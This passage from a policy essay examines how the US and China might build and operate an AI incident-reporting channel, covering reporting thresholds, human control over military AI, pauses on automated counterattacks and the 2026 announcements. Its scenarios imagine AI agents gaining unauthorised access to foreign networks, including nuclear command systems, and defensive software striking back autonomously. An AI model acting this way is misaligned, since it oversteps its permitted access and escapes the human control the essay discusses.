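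- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups for military and non-military matters, with technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Industry members matter because a company may be the first to know about a problem. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships.

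Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a forum going if it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and benefits both sides. But a regular schedule did not protect the maritime talks from a political crisis. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, although the two sides returned to the same forum in 2024.

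American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent mainly technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, primarily because of how it was staffed. A channel staffed by career officials in matching posts might last longer.

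The forum would save time at almost every stage, but only indirectly, and only if its members had done their work before the crisis. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina suggests joint or parallel scenario exercises, which would show whether members had done that work. Officials could also time each stage of an exercise to learn how long approval takes, which no public source establishes for Beijing.

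### Which incidents to report

Experts interviewed by VOA disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government tells the other. Triolo expects reports whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other Internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects reports only for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says news of an incident in nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

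The table applies these tests to four imagined incidents that affect the other country.

| Incident | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious harm | Critical system, so leaders hear quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a portal of health statistics | Report | No report | No |
| An AI-driven attack shuts down a hospital | Report | Report | Uncertain |
| An agent sits in a nuclear command network without damaging it | Report | No report | Yes |
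| A worm written by people wrecks a port's computers | No report | No report, if the channel is only for AI | No, if the channel is only for AI |

A threshold based on harm leaves out the intruder who enters nuclear command systems without doing damage, which may be the most dangerous of the four cases. A threshold based on access includes that case, but also minor incidents that might obscure the serious reports and embarrass the sender for little purpose. Governments could use both, with technicians exchanging reports of unauthorised access and leaders hearing only about incidents in critical systems. Triolo thinks the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff in any case.

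The last row shows a drawback of limiting the channel to AI incidents. Investigators may need days to establish that an AI system carried out an intrusion, and t_notice grows if officials wait for that finding. An officer on watch can more quickly apply a test based on facts already visible, such as which system is affected and whether it still works. A sensible rule would let governments report a suspected AI incident and correct the label later.

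### Giving leaders longer to decide

When no message can arrive in time, governments can try to delay the decision. Sisson's rule that only a human may begin an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command would prevent some of the fastest and most dangerous events. If it also covered counterattacks, it would help in the case of the two automated defences, because the first response would need a human order. If officials took six hours to decide on that order, as they do for the second response in that case, the rival's explanation would arrive after two hours, before they had decided.

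However, the rule as Sisson words it would still let software strike back at an ordinary server. The victim of an attack also cannot tell whether a person ordered it, so each government would largely have to trust the other to comply.

The two presidents may have accepted a broader version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed the day before to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence, he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An automatic counterattack on one foreign server would violate the first wording but perhaps not the second.

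VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gives a vaguer account, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A narrower statement that Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 covers human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not a cyber attack on the networks that carry the order.

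Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to decide and act faster than an opponent. Commanders with that aim will not easily accept a slower procedure. Liao supports human control but wants clear rules on which decisions people must make, since commanders under pressure might otherwise come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

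A built-in pause would be a simpler safeguard. Defensive software could block traffic and isolate machines at once, but would have to wait a fixed time before acting in a foreign network. In the example of the two automated defences, a message takes 120 minutes to arrive, so a 30-minute pause would end too early. Thirty minutes might still be enough for the country's own officers to look at the damage and cancel the counterattack. A three-hour pause would also give them an hour to consider the rival's message.

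A government can adopt such a pause alone. An automated exchange continues only while both programs retaliate, so if one waits, the exchange stops for that long, whatever the other country has decided. The pause prolongs the harm when only a counterattack, such as disabling a control server abroad, could stop it quickly. An attacker who knows the pause's length could also plan to finish within it. Blocking the attack on domestic networks limits this risk, and an officer could end the pause early if the case for a counterattack was clear.

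### The US–China channel of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, as a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries agreed to open the incident channel in September, during talks between economic officials in New York. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials discussed early warnings of potential threats. Before the summit in Washington, Bessent mentioned uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups as two of the risks the channel might address, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

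Both governments then announced the result. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (AFP in Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Xinhua in Global Times, 2026) summarises the Chinese release.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese release, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
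| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Channel | A "bilateral communication channel" for incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Incidents that qualify | Not stated | Not stated |
| Office that answers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time limit for a message or reply | Not stated | Not stated |

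The two texts agree that there will be a channel, but on little else that an officer on watch would need. The only deadline is for the next round of talks. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the American announcement gives no starting date for the channel. The different terms for AI may not matter much, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but a narrow reading of that term could exclude an ordinary fault in a defensive program.

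China's commerce ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade talks, are in charge of the dialogue and have already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry did not name anyone in charge of the channel. Both men are senior enough to get a message to their presidents, presumably quickly, but neither runs the armed forces or the agencies that investigate intrusions.

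The Chinese release also announced a separate military arrangement, under which the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November and discussed how to exchange information promptly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. If a defensive program struck a foreign network by mistake, officials would first have to decide whether to treat it as an AI incident or a military one.

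In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) calls it planned, and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that either side could use it to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

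Public evidence up to the end of November 2026 shows an agreement to build a channel, but not that the channel works or that the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the channel's status that month is uncertain.

### From the laboratory to the other government

The first delay may come before either government knows about an incident. Triolo proposes requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, but neither summit text includes this requirement. When Ruhl wrote in 2024, a US executive order required AI companies to tell the government about major training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. OpenAI waited 26 days before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and even a perfect hotline between governments would not have shortened that wait.

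How quickly companies should have to report depends on the incident. Suppose they had to report within 24 hours, and approval, sending and reading took another eight. The message would arrive after 32 hours, well within the seven days of the worm case but too late for a government that had to decide within six hours. Companies would therefore need to report incidents in critical systems much sooner, perhaps by telephoning immediately, before they had confirmed the facts.

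Approval would take as long as before, because the published terms give nobody standing permission to send a message. Either He or Bessent might still have to consult his president after learning of an incident, and Freeman's estimate of several days would apply on the Chinese side. A list of qualifying incidents and a holding message that watch officers could send on their own authority would save more time here than any new equipment.

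Sending is probably the easiest stage to fix, since the two governments could start with an existing line. The reading stage is harder to judge until they name an office at each end to receive messages. A report about a runaway agent that reaches a finance ministry on a Saturday night may wait until Monday unless someone on duty there knows which engineers to call.

VOA quotes Triolo as saying that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability depends on how the two governments protect sensitive information. A useful warning may reveal a weakness that the sender has not fixed. A first message that named only the affected system and a contact would reveal less, and officials could send the technical details once they had fixed it.
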